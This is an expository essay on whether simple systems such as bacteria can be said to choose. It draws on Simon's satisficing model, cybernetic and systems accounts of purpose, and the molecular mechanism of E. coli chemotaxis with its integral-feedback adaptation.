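# Satisficing choice and the projection of consequences in purposive systems without intention or awareness

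## What does it mean to say that a simple system chooses?

To choose, in the everyday sense, is to want something, see more than one way of getting it and settle on one. Most people would agree that humans, and perhaps the cleverer animals, do this. Some biologists and philosophers also speak of choice in single cells. They mean that a bacterium, for example, could do more than one thing and that which one it does depends partly on the likely consequences. They don't claim that it deliberates.

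Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) state this view in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, as part of a larger account of how organisms pick out the few features of the world that matter to them. They argue that every organism has at least one goal, to stay alive, and that it has a reason to act because it can die. To make success more likely, it must make the right "choice" (the quotation marks are theirs), which means selecting from its repertoire an action or strategy that "satisfices in a given situation". This requires a reasonably reliable way of assessing what its actions may lead to. They then generalise to any purposive system, meaning any system that tends towards a goal and can reach it by more than one course of action. Such a system can do one thing rather than another "because of its (likely) consequences", and neither intention nor awareness may play any part in the explanation.

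The main example is a bacterium swimming in water where the sugar is more concentrated on one side. The cell can keep swimming in the same direction or switch to another. It switches less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so over time it drifts towards the food. It can get away from a poison in much the same way.

### Taking the claim apart

A repertoire is the set of actions a system can perform. A stone rolling downhill has a repertoire of one, so it has nothing to select. The bacterium has a slightly larger repertoire, but Jaeger and colleagues admit that it has few alternative paths of action, very little flexibility and no self-reflection. Larger organisms have more structured repertoires, in which some actions are riskier or take more effort than others, and some make sense only in a certain order.

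The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" for accepting an option that meets a threshold instead of seeking the best one. Jaeger and colleagues use it more loosely, for rules of thumb that work well enough in situations like those that the agent or its ancestors have met before. This looser use describes how actions turn out and leaves open whether anything inside the organism compares an option with a threshold. A bacterium that finds enough food to live on satisfices in this sense, even if nothing in it ever judged the food sufficient and stopped looking. Jaeger and colleagues also treat satisficing as the mark of the *right* choice, though a poor choice would presumably still be a choice.

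For both reasons, I would leave satisficing out of the definition. A system chooses in the thin sense when it selects one action from a repertoire because of that action's likely consequences, and it need not have intentions or awareness to do so. Whether thin choosers satisfice is a separate question, since a system that always picked the highest-scoring action could also be a thin chooser.

In a thin chooser, the likely result of an action must make a difference to whether the action happens, and any process that brings this about counts as a projection of consequences. A roulette wheel produces one of dozens of possible results, but not because of anything that follows from that result. For the bacterium, Jaeger and colleagues locate a large part of the process in the past. Over countless generations, the cells whose habits led them to food and away from poison were the ones that survived,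 and today's cell inherits the habit. They call this habit a predictive internal model, following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whose "anticipatory systems" change their state now according to a prediction made by a model inside them. The model is a physical part of the cell and exists now, so the future does not have to affect the present. The prediction can also fail, since, as they point out, the top of a sugar gradient outside the laboratory does not always have food.

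### The cell and the driver

The thin sense of choosing leaves out intention and awareness. Both are present when a woman leaving work chooses between the motorway and the back roads. She intends to be home by six. An intention is an agent's commitment to bring about an outcome it has in mind. If she found the motorway closed, she would still be committed to getting home by six and would look for another way to do it. She is also aware of what she is doing. The two roads and the clock are present in her experience, and she could tell a passenger about them.

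She also has some sort of map in her head. The map is a representation, which is an internal state that stands for something else, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour by standing for it. Suppose her map still shows a bridge that the council pulled down last week. She will drive to where the bridge was, and the error in her map explains why.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, the bacterium has no intention and no awareness. They are more guarded about representation. Its internal models "need not be explicit representations", they write, and they would speak of representations only in a small set of highly complex animals. In one passage they say that the models of anticipatory systems can and often do go wrong, but in a later one they describe the bacterium as "too simple to have a wrong model of the world" and reserve that kind of error for cognitive systems, which can take the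 world to be other than it is. Perhaps they mean that the cell's swim can end badly without anything in the cell having been false. That is a fair reading, but it leaves unclear what the word "model" adds.

The driver and the bacterium can each go more than one way, and the likely results affect which way each goes. The comparison seems less strained given that the driver does not deliberate every evening. Most days she takes the usual road while thinking about something else, and it would be odd to deny that she took it because it leads home. This is probably the best intuitive support for the thin sense, but it is limited, because her habit grew out of trips she once made on purpose and she can start thinking again if there are roadworks. The bacterium has no such history and cannot deliberate when conditions change.

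### Why they want so thin a notion

Jaeger and colleagues want an account of agency that fits every organism. They had two existing accounts of relevance to build on. An economic account describes an agent that divides its resources among competing goals, and predictive processing describes an agent that gives more weight to the sensory input it has predicted well. Jaeger and colleagues object that both accounts start from an agent that already has goals, and that the economic account also assumes intention. These assumptions do little harm when the agent is a person, but they make the accounts useless for a bacterium, where the presence of goals and the selection of actions are exactly what needs explaining.

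Jaeger and colleagues therefore exclude intention and awareness by stipulation. They report no experiment showing that bacteria lack awareness, and they say that they offer no definition of subjective awareness. A reader who thinks that choosing requires an intention can accept every fact about the swimming cell and still conclude that bacteria don't choose. The stipulation gives that reader no reason to change their mind, but a demonstration that the cell and the person do the same kind of thing might. Jaeger and colleagues believe that they do, and describe the difference between a bacterium adjusting its course and a human weighing up whether to explore or stay put as "merely one of complexity".

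Jaeger and colleagues also mean "choice" literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which involves treating a system *as if* it were a rational agent because doing so helps to predict it. Jaeger and colleagues reject this as a description of what organisms are. They put "choice" in scare quotes, which might suggest some hesitation, but two sentences later they write of "adequate choices" without quotation marks.

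Biologists now seldom make agency depend on conscious intention, according to the science writer Philip Ball's survey of the field, *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023). Ball recalls that Aristotle thought it absurd to deny that a thing has a purpose merely because nobody sees it deliberate, while Descartes thought that only human beings, who alone had immortal souls, could choose. Ball also reports that the main tendency in modern biology is to do without agency altogether and regard cells as sophisticated machines. Biologists therefore still disagree about agency, though mostly not about whether it requires intention.

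Agency is a wider notion than choice. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, find agency in everything alive, but they count metabolism and growth as forms of it. They arrange agency in levels and put the pursuit of preconceived goals at an extended level that they associate especially with human beings. On that scheme, a cell can be an agent by keeping its chemistry going, even if it never selects one action over another. Choice in the thin sense requires more than a cell maintaining itself, but much less than a preconceived goal.

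### Purpose as feedback

The idea that something without a mind might have a purpose is older than any of these papers. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published its best-known modern version during the Second World War. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, and it became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

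Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague. They made the idea more definite with negative feedback, in which the distance still separating the object from its goal controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. A clock doesn't, however orderly it is, because its hands are not moving toward any final condition, and neither does a gun, which can be fired at random as easily as at a target. The paper also answered the old objection that a purpose requires a cause later in time than its effect. Steering needs only an error signal, which exists in the present. Jaeger and colleagues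 argue in essentially the same way when they place the predictive model physically inside the cell.

The two papers seem to disagree about prediction, however. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. A cat chasing a mouse predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse will be. An amoeba merely follows the source it is reacting to, and they saw no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. They classed even a bloodhound following a trail as non-predictive, because a smell indicates only where things are. They would surely have said the same of a bacterium following sugar, yet Jaeger and colleagues offer it as a basic case of anticipation. Much of the conflict is over words. In 1943 prediction meant working out the path of something that moves, while in 2024 it means having a built-in bias towards what has usually turned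 out well. But the later sense is far easier to satisfy, and much of the claim about bacteria depends on it.

Another difference concerns what is chosen. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that when a man decides to drink from a glass of water, he selects the purpose, and the reaching follows automatically without his commanding particular muscles. In describing the swimming bacterium, Jaeger and colleagues instead emphasize the selection of movements to serve a goal that comes with being alive.

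### Selecting means and selecting ends

In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), the management scientist Russell Ackoff based a classification of systems on this difference. He began by separating reactions from responses. An event is enough by itself to cause a reaction, as when flipping a switch turns on a lamp. A response also needs something from the system, as when a person turns on the lamp because it is getting dark. Only systems that respond have any choice about what they do. Ackoff then sorted systems by whether they choose their behaviour and whether they choose its outcome.

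| Ackoff's class | Behaviour | Outcome | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but the triggering event settles it | Fixed | A heating system with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | Chosen | Fixed | An electronic rat that tries different turns until it solves a maze |
| Purposive | Chosen | Varies, but the initiating event settles it | A computer that plays noughts and crosses and draughts |
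| Purposeful | Chosen | Chosen | A human being |

A purposive system, in Ackoff's wording, does "choose the means by which to pursue its goals" but does not select the goals. The computer tries to win whichever game somebody tells it to play. A purposeful system "selects ends as well as means and thus displays will". The terms are easy to confuse, since the torpedo that was called purposeful in 1943 would not be purposeful in Ackoff's sense. Engineers still use his pair of terms and apply them broadly. SEBoK's *Purposive (glossary)*, an entry in the online guide to the systems engineering body of knowledge, counts most machines and software as purposive, along with people carrying out set tasks on demand. SEBoK's *Purposeful (glossary)* counts "sufficiently complex machines" as purposeful, along with human beings.

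Jaeger and colleagues would reject all of this for machines, which they describe as purely reactive and as having only the purposes that someone outside gives them. But they wrote "any purposive system", and a draughts program is a purposive system by Ackoff's definition.

The bacterium is harder to place in the table. Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms set their own goals, and they describe a cell that has conflicting goals when it meets sugar and poison in the same place. Taken at face value, that would make the cell purposeful, at the top of the table with people. But if a given change in the sugar always produced the same change in the swimming, the cell would only react, and Ackoff would have to class it with the thermostat, which does not choose anything.

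Whether a bacterium chooses can't be settled by definition, because it depends on what happens inside the cell between detecting sugar and swimming. Even if the cell does select, it may act because of the consequences of *this* swim or only because of what happened to its ancestors. It is also unclear whether a habit that worked for them can be called a prediction when it represents nothing, and whether any simple organism satisfices in Simon's stricter sense, with a threshold that an option has to meet. If the thin sense of choice does hold for bacteria, we still need to explain why it doesn't apply to the draughts program, and whether an engineer could make an artificial agent stop at good enough.

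## What is satisficing, and how does it differ from optimising?

To optimise is to select the option that scores highest on a stated measure. The economic theory of Herbert Simon's day described a chooser who does this knowing all the options and what each will lead to (or at least the odds), and who ranks every result on one scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replied that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations, or could make them, in choices of any complexity. He thought introspection supported him, though he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious. Although he was arguing against economists, he wrote about "organisms" from the start, and he wanted a kind of rational behaviour that a creature with limited information and limited computing power could manage.

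### The 1955 model

Simon kept the economists' framework but required less of the chooser. A chooser has a set of alternatives (its repertoire) and may consider only some of them. Each alternative leads to one or more possible outcomes, and each outcome has a pay-off, which is its value to the chooser. The textbook optimiser needs a number for every pay-off and usually a probability for every outcome. Simon's chooser only has to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, represented mathematically as pay-offs of 1 and 0.

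Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is his aspiration level, a term from psychology for the threshold an option must meet before the chooser accepts it. This treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good, although the seller would obviously prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers was that the seller may never have to choose between the two. If offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, he needs a way to tell which to accept. Another was that two categories can be a tolerable approximation where extra money soon stops mattering much.

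With the pay-offs simplified, the chooser can work backwards. It picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all fall among them. Simon thought that chess players often do this in the middle of a game. White looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever Black replies, and tries another move if some reply prevents this. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but he had to look at fewer than 100. Two positions analysed by one man are slight evidence about how chess players think, but they show how much work the procedure can save. Simon said that the saving depends on the game. If few won positions were clearly won, the player would again have to explore an enormous tree.

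Most real actions would fail a rule that required every possible outcome to be satisfactory. Simon (1953) also gave looser rules in a RAND Corporation draft of the same title, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. A chooser might accept an action if its average pay-off reached a set figure, or if the probability of its pay-off falling below that figure was small enough. Under either rule, the chooser accepts an action that passes and doesn't search for the one with the highest average or the smallest risk.

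In most theories of rational choice, the chooser evaluates every alternative before choosing one. Simon's chooser examines alternatives one after another and takes the first satisfactory one, so the choice depends on the order. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. If one does, he might have played it instead had he looked at the moves in a different order. An optimiser would choose the same option in any order, except when options tie.

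The aspiration level can also move. If the chooser finds satisfactory options easily, the level rises, and if it finds them with difficulty, the level falls. Simon called this a "vague principle" and said there were several ways to make it exact. It fills a hole in the model, because nothing guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, and a falling aspiration level will sooner or later turn some option into one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, boil the procedure down to three steps:

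1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it, and take that option.
3. If nothing has met it within a fixed period, adjust the level by a set amount and go back to searching.

A chooser who finds nothing acceptable can also look for more alternatives. Simon supposed that organisms differ in how far they search and how far they lower their standards, and he described those that search further as more persistent. He had given students and friends a problem in which one alternative would bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't work out. They were extremely reluctant to choose only from the alternatives given, and tried to invent safer ones.

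### An animal looking for food

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" a year later in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where he simplified his model of the chooser much further. The ant biologist Nigel Franks works through this model in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies* and suggests that it makes Simon one of the first behavioural ecologists, biologists who study how animals' decisions suit their surroundings.

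An imaginary animal lives on a flat plain covered by a branching network of paths. Some junctions, scattered at random, each hold enough food for one meal. The animal can only rest, explore or eat. It explores at random until it sees food, then goes to it and eats. If a meal gives it more energy than it needs to find the next one, it has time to rest.

The animal's survival depends on four quantities. Two describe its surroundings, where p is the proportion of points that have food and d is the number of paths leading on from each point. The other two describe the animal itself, where v is the number of moves ahead it can see and H is the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

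From where it stands, the animal can see d points one move away, d^2 points two moves away, and so on out to d^v points at the edge of its vision. Each move brings a fresh d^v points into view at that edge. Any one of them lacks food with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^(d^v). The animal can't spend all H moves exploring, because it needs v of them to reach food that it spots at the edge. That leaves H − v moves, and it starves if every one of them reveals nothing. To get the chance of that, multiply the one-move probability by itself H − v times. The animal's chance of finding food in time is what remains:

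P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food (p = 0.0001), ten paths lead from each point and the animal sees three moves ahead (v = 3). Each move then reveals 1,000 new points, with a chance of about 0.095 that at least one of them has food. Simon allowed 100 moves for exploring, so H − v is 100 and H is 103. The chance of starving is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. Franks gives the rounder figure of one in 10,000, and prints the chance of survival as 0.9995, a misprint for 0.99995. If H were 100, the animal would have 97 exploring moves and its chance of starving would be about 0.00006.

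The formula also gives the effect of changing one parameter at a time. Simon varied the number of moves and the range of sight. The row for scarcer food uses the same formula with p halved.

| Change to the example | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 133 exploring moves instead of 100 | About 1 in 600,000 |
| Sight of four moves ahead instead of three | Less than 1 in 10^43 |
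| Half as much food | About 1 in 150 |
| No sight, so that it must land on food by luck | About 99 in 100 |

Sight makes such a difference because each extra move the animal can see ahead multiplies the newly visible points by ten. This probably overstates the benefit, because the derivation treats every point that comes into view as new, whereas on a real plain many paths would soon lead back to the same places. The formula also makes a smaller error in the other direction by ignoring what the animal can see before it takes a step. It would see about 1,110 points, and roughly one time in ten there would be food among them.

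The animal has to recognise food, walk towards it and stop when it has eaten. It doesn't need a utility function, meaning a scale for comparing the value of any two results. Nor does it need the formula, which is for someone who wants to know whether the animal will live. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon saw a likeness to the robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built small wheeled machines that steered by light. Miłkowski adds that Simon never explained behaviour by the environment alone. The animal's inner limits go with it from one place to another, so they help to explain its behaviour in each one.

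An aspiration level is harder to find here than in the sale of the house, because all the meals are the same size and the animal never turns one down. But it does stop looking and rest once it has enough to last until the next meal, although it could have gone on. Most of its wandering is not choice even in the thin sense, since it picks paths at random, regardless of where they lead. Only its turn towards food it can see would count as choice.

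The behavioural ecologists David Stephens and John Krebs criticised the suggestion that organisms satisfice, and Franks partly agrees. He writes that in the struggle for existence, the efficient should in time replace the merely sufficient. Simon's figures suggest the same thing. The animal runs a risk of one in 22,000 at every meal, which adds up to more than 4 per cent over a thousand meals. A better forager would have an advantage even with no rivals on the plain, and a larger one if rivals were eating the food. Franks's defence is that the environment sets many of the limits on what any forager can achieve. He also draws on the social scientist Fred Emery, who placed Simon's plain in the simplest of four classes of environment. Food there is scattered at random, so there is no pattern to learn. If the food lay in patches, an animal that could learn where they were would do better than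 one that wandered.

### More than one need

Animals need water as well as food, and a person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige. An optimiser has to put these on one scale, which requires an exchange rate between, say, warm winters and money. Simon doubted that organisms have such rates. He instead gave each need its own aspiration level and counted an option as satisfactory only if it met all of them. The forager in his 1956 model, as Franks quotes him, follows "a path that will permit satisfaction at some specified level of all its needs". Simon described the model in much the same way in the chapter of his autobiography posted as *Models of my life 3*.

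On this scheme, another need adds little risk. If water were scattered over the plain exactly as food is, and the animal had 100 exploring moves to find it too, its chance of failing to find one or the other would be about 0.00009, twice the chance for food alone, provided that looking for one didn't use up the moves it needed for the other. But if the animal is hungry and thirsty at once, with food in one direction and water in the other, two thresholds don't determine which way it should go. It needs a further rule, such as first replenishing whichever supply will run out sooner.

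Separate thresholds can also lead a chooser to reject good options. Someone who insists on a minimum salary and a minimum number of sunny days will refuse a job that pays three times that salary in a town one sunny day short of the minimum. An optimiser with an exchange rate between salary and sunny days would take the job. Simon's chooser could accept it only by lowering its minimum for sunny days.

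### Is it just optimising with the cost of looking included?

An economist can accept most of this but deny that it is new. A seller who takes the first offer above $15,000 may have worked out that waiting for a better one isn't worth the time and effort. If so, he is an optimiser who has included the search itself in his calculation.

A small example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a seller's offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look at a new offer costs him 0.02. If the best offer so far is t, another look will beat it with probability 1 − t, and when it does, the improvement will average (1 − t)/2. The expected gain from looking again is therefore (1 − t)^2/2. This equals the cost of 0.02 when t is 0.8 and exceeds it when t is lower, so the best policy is to take the first offer of 0.8 or more. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average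 and costs 0.10. The accepted offer averages 0.90, which leaves the seller with 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5 he would end up with 0.71, and with a threshold of 0.95 only about 0.58, because he would spend so much on looking.

Now take a satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 0.8. It accepts and refuses exactly the same offers as the optimiser. Nor is this a quirk of the example, since Artinger and colleagues report that the best solution to a search problem often has the form of a threshold. Simon had proved something of the kind himself. In an appendix to the 1955 paper he showed that the best price for the house seller to insist on today is the amount he could expect to get by refusing today's offers and carrying on in the best way. (The 0.80 left over in the example equals the threshold for the same reason.)

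But he also said that the seller would need "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of all the relevant future offers to work out that price. A seller without it would start with a high price, watch what came in and adjust. Simon agreed that there would be an optimal degree of persistence if pay-offs and the cost of finding alternatives could be measured on one scale, but his central argument was that the organism generally doesn't know these costs. A satisficer can have an aspiration level of 0.8 without knowing how offers are distributed or what a look costs. It may have arrived at the number by trial and error, or inherited it.

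The two behave differently when conditions change. If the cost of a look rises to 0.08, an optimiser who knows this lowers its threshold to 0.6. A satisficer that responds only to how often it finds acceptable offers will stay at 0.8, because it finds them as often as before, and will average 0.5 where the optimiser averages 0.6. If the cost instead stays at 0.02 but the market collapses and no offer exceeds 0.5, the informed optimiser drops to about 0.36 at once. A satisficer that lowers its level by 0.1 after every five failures will make twenty useless looks, costing 0.4 in all, before any offer can pass. The satisficer does worse in both cases because it doesn't know what has changed, which is consistent with the reply's claim that real organisms are ignorant in this way and have to act anyway.

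A further reply doesn't depend on how much the chooser knows. Suppose the seller tries to calculate the best amount of searching. The calculation also takes effort, so he should ask how much calculating is worthwhile. Answering that takes effort too, which raises the same question again. At some point he has to stop without having worked out that this is the best place to stop.

The regress rules out a chooser who optimises at every level, but not one who optimises the search without optimising the calculation. The threshold might also come from outside the chooser. A company can give its buyers a threshold that an analyst computed, and natural selection can leave an animal with a threshold close to the best one, even though no animal calculated it. Avoiding the regress also doesn't ensure that a satisficer stops in a sensible place, since an aspiration level of 0.1 avoids it just as well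 as one of 0.8.

### Small worlds and large ones

How much these replies matter depends on what anyone could know about the setting. Artinger and colleagues start from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice assumes a complete list of the possible states of the world and their consequences. Under risk, the chooser has both this list and the probabilities, as in roulette. Under ambiguity, it has only the list. Decision theorists call both settings small worlds, because all the options and outcomes are specified in advance. In a large world they are not, and Artinger and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for this case. Their example, taken from Savage, is planning a picnic. The planner can't list everything that might happen, and Savage didn't think his theory should apply there.

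The rules of chess fix every possible game, so it is a small world, but there are about 10^120 possible games and nobody can find the best move by going through them all. Artinger and colleagues call such problems intractable and group them with uncertainty, because in both cases the chooser can't determine the best action.

Under risk, they argue, optimising is the standard for comparison, and satisficing typically does worse. The search example fits this, since a satisficer there can at best match an optimiser. Under uncertainty, there is no known best option to compare against, but researchers can test different strategies on the same problems and see which does better. Simple rules sometimes beat elaborate ones, because a complicated method has to estimate more quantities from the same limited data and so has more to get wrong.

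This answers people who treat satisficing as a defect, but the evidence is looser than it sounds, because Artinger and colleagues count a rule as satisficing if it searches and uses a threshold to decide when to stop. One of their most successful rules predicts that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was within a set number of days. The rule forecasts well and uses a threshold, but nobody has accepted an option as good enough. The used-car dealers they describe are much closer to Simon's seller. Nearly all of them start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. This shows that people use Simon's procedure in a large world and fit it to local conditions, but it does not show that the procedure earns them more than another method would.

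### How a choice is made and how good it is

Satisficing in Simon's strict sense is a way of choosing, so a result that falls short of the best doesn't prove that anyone satisficed. A seller who misjudges the market may try to optimise and still sell for far less than he could have got. The seller who satisfices by taking the first offer above $15,000 may, by luck, get the highest price that anyone would ever have offered.

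Many writers use "satisficing" for anything short of optimising. Artinger and colleagues couldn't find this use in Simon's early work and think it came in later, once the word had come to stand for his whole criticism of economics. Some economists would say that the process of choosing doesn't matter. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough, so people may be treated *as if* they optimised, whatever goes on in their heads. That is reasonable for predicting prices, but it doesn't help explain what a chooser is doing, because two processes can give the same result, as the optimiser and the satisficer at 0.8 did.

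A related argument treats satisficing as a kind of optimising. If every satisfactory outcome scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0, a satisficer always picks an option with the highest available score. This is true when the chooser knows what each action will lead to, but when outcomes are uncertain, maximising the expected score is different from satisficing. Artinger and colleagues cite an economic model of someone who minimises the probability of bankruptcy, which is equivalent to maximising the expected value of such a score. Offered one plan with a 95 per cent chance of staying solvent and another with 99 per cent, that person takes the second, and would drop it for a third with 99.9. A satisficer who requires 95 per cent takes the first plan and stops looking.

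According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon later preferred "best so far" to "good enough" as a summary of his idea. With a single fixed threshold, the two descriptions agree, because the accepted option meets the threshold and every earlier one fell below it. They can differ if the threshold changes. A seller who refuses 0.75 while holding out for 0.8, then lowers his threshold to 0.7 and accepts 0.71, has accepted an offer that is good enough by his new standard but worse than the one he refused.

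To find out whether a chooser satisfices, an observer has to look at how it searches and when it stops, or change the conditions and watch what it does. A satisficer's choice should depend on the order in which it meets the options. It should stop at an acceptable option even when the next one is better. If it adjusts its aspiration level as Simon supposed, that level should drop after a run of failures. Experimenters have run such tests by recording what people inspect before they choose.

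## How does a bacterium select its next move?

Biologists have studied chemotaxis in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* since the 1960s. The cell has two movements: a run, in which it swims roughly straight ahead, and a tumble, in which it stops and turns in a more or less random direction. It cannot steer towards anything, and it reaches food only because some runs last longer than others.

Some larger cells compare the concentration of a chemical at their front and back ends. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that *E. coli* is too small for this, because random jostling turns the cell round before such a tiny difference could give a reliable reading. Instead, as it swims, the cell compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago.

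### From the receptors to the motors

*Grounding cognition* (Bechtel and Bich, 2021) describes how an *E. coli* cell moves. The cell has five to ten flagella, long filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments come together and push the cell forward in a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles. The motors switch between the two directions even when nothing around the cell is changing, so signals from outside only change how likely each direction is.

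These signals reach the motors through a protein called CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate group, it binds to the base of a motor and makes the motor turn clockwise. The enzyme CheA, which sits beside the receptors, attaches the phosphate, and another protein, CheZ, removes it. The cell therefore tumbles more when CheA is more active.

The receptors span the cell membrane, and *E. coli* has five types. One type binds the amino acid aspartate, and another binds the sugars ribose and galactose. When more attractant binds, CheA's activity drops within about a twentieth of a second. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the motors turn counterclockwise for longer and the run continues.

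If the mechanism ended there, the cell would respond to how much attractant was around it, not to whether the amount was rising. In a rich patch it would almost stop tumbling, even while swimming out of it.

### A memory made of methyl groups

Two more enzymes make the response temporary. CheR attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors at a steady rate, and CheB removes them. The more tags the receptors carry, the more active CheA is at any given level of attractant. CheB works fast only when CheA has attached a phosphate to it, so when attractant makes CheA less active, CheB becomes less active too. Tags then build up, and CheA's activity rises back towards its usual level.

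CheA's activity recovers slowly after the attractant concentration changes. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, fixed 442 cells in place inside a small chamber and repeatedly raised or lowered the concentration by 10 per cent. CheA's activity changed almost at once, then took about ten seconds to return most of the way to its earlier level. During that time, the tags still reflect the concentration from a few seconds earlier, while the bound attractant reflects the current one, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two.

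Leaving out the first fraction of a second, the curve that Mattingly and colleagues fitted to their data amounts to this:

activity = resting activity − G × (L − M)

L is the logarithm of the current concentration. M is a running average of L in which the value from ten seconds ago has a little over a third of the weight of the present one. G is a constant that measures how sensitive the cell is. While the cell swims into higher concentrations, L stays above M, so CheA's activity stays low and the cell tumbles less often. While it swims into lower concentrations, L stays below M and the cell tumbles more often. If the concentration stops changing, M matches L within about half a minute and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling.

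Because the formula is logarithmic, the response depends on the percentage change in concentration. Over the range where the formula holds, a rise from 10 units to 11 has the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110. Bechtel and Bich report that the whole system can respond to gradients over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

### A cell on a gentle slope

Mattingly and colleagues also tracked freely swimming cells. A typical cell swam at 22.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, spent 89 per cent of its time running and made about one run a second. In the steepest gradient they used, the concentration rose by 49 per cent over a millimetre, so a one-second run straight up it would raise the concentration around the cell by only 0.9 per cent.

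The cells drifted up the gradient at an average of about 1.7 micrometres per second, less than 8 per cent of their swimming speed. It is possible to work back from this to the run lengths. Suppose that runs are straight, that an average run lasts one second and that every tumble turns the cell to a completely random direction. The measured drift then requires roughly these figures:

| Direction of run | Average duration | Tumbles per second of running | Average distance | Runs longer than 2 seconds |
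|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up the gradient | 1.26 s | 0.80 | 28 µm | 20% |
| Across it | 1.00 s | 1.00 | 23 µm | 14% |
| Straight down | 0.74 s | 1.35 | 17 µm | 7% |

One run straight up the gradient and one straight down it move the cell a net distance of nearly 12 micrometres up the gradient. With the two tumbles, this takes about 2.25 seconds, so the cell gains about 5 micrometres per second. But most runs are at an angle to the gradient, and averaging over all directions cuts the gain to a third, which matches the measured rate of 1.7 micrometres per second. At that rate, the cell takes almost ten minutes to climb a millimetre and swims nearly 12 millimetres to do so.

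Chance still strongly affects how long each run lasts. About one in fifteen runs straight down the gradient lasts longer than two seconds, while more than half of the runs straight up end within one second. An observer could infer very little about the direction of the food from a single run.

### Why the cell returns exactly to its resting rate

After a step up in attractant concentration, CheA's activity returns to its starting level, or very close to it. If it settled slightly below that level, the cell would tumble a little too seldom in rich surroundings, whether or not they were getting richer. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained the return using integral feedback, an idea from engineering.

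If a heater's power depends on how far a room is below its target temperature, the room will settle somewhat below the target on a cold day, because with no gap there would be no heat. Engineers solve this by having the controller add up the gap over time. As long as any gap remains, the total keeps growing and so does the power, so the system can settle only when the gap is zero. This is called integral feedback, after the integral in calculus, which is a running total.

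In the bacterium, the methyl groups are the running total. Suppose that CheR adds them at a constant rate r, and that CheB removes them at a rate b × A, where A is CheA's activity. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when r = b × A, which means that

A = r / b

The attractant concentration does not appear in this equation. Adding ten times as much sugar to the water leaves the receptors with more methyl groups, but CheA's activity returns to its previous level.

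This result requires that CheB's rate not depend directly on how many methyl groups there are to remove. If the rate were instead b × A × m, where m is the number of methyl groups, the activity would settle at r / (b × m). More sugar leaves more methyl groups on the receptors, so the cell would stay below its old activity for as long as the sugar was there. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* gives the same condition formally for another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, in which the methylation rate may depend on the receptors' activity but must not depend directly on how methylated they already are.

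Cells of the same strain contain different amounts of these enzymes, so a mechanism that needed finely matched quantities would often fail. With integral feedback, a cell with twice as much CheR would have a different r / b, and so a different resting rate of tumbling, but it would still return exactly to that rate. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theory and experiments by Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler, who found that adaptation stays precise despite large changes in the amounts of the proteins and in how fast they work.

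Adaptation is less exact in the cell than in the equation, because CheR's rate is never perfectly constant and a receptor has room for only a few methyl groups. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation might serve them well enough. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that integral feedback guarantees a return to resting activity only if the input stays constant. A swimming cell seldom meets this condition, because its own movement keeps changing the input.

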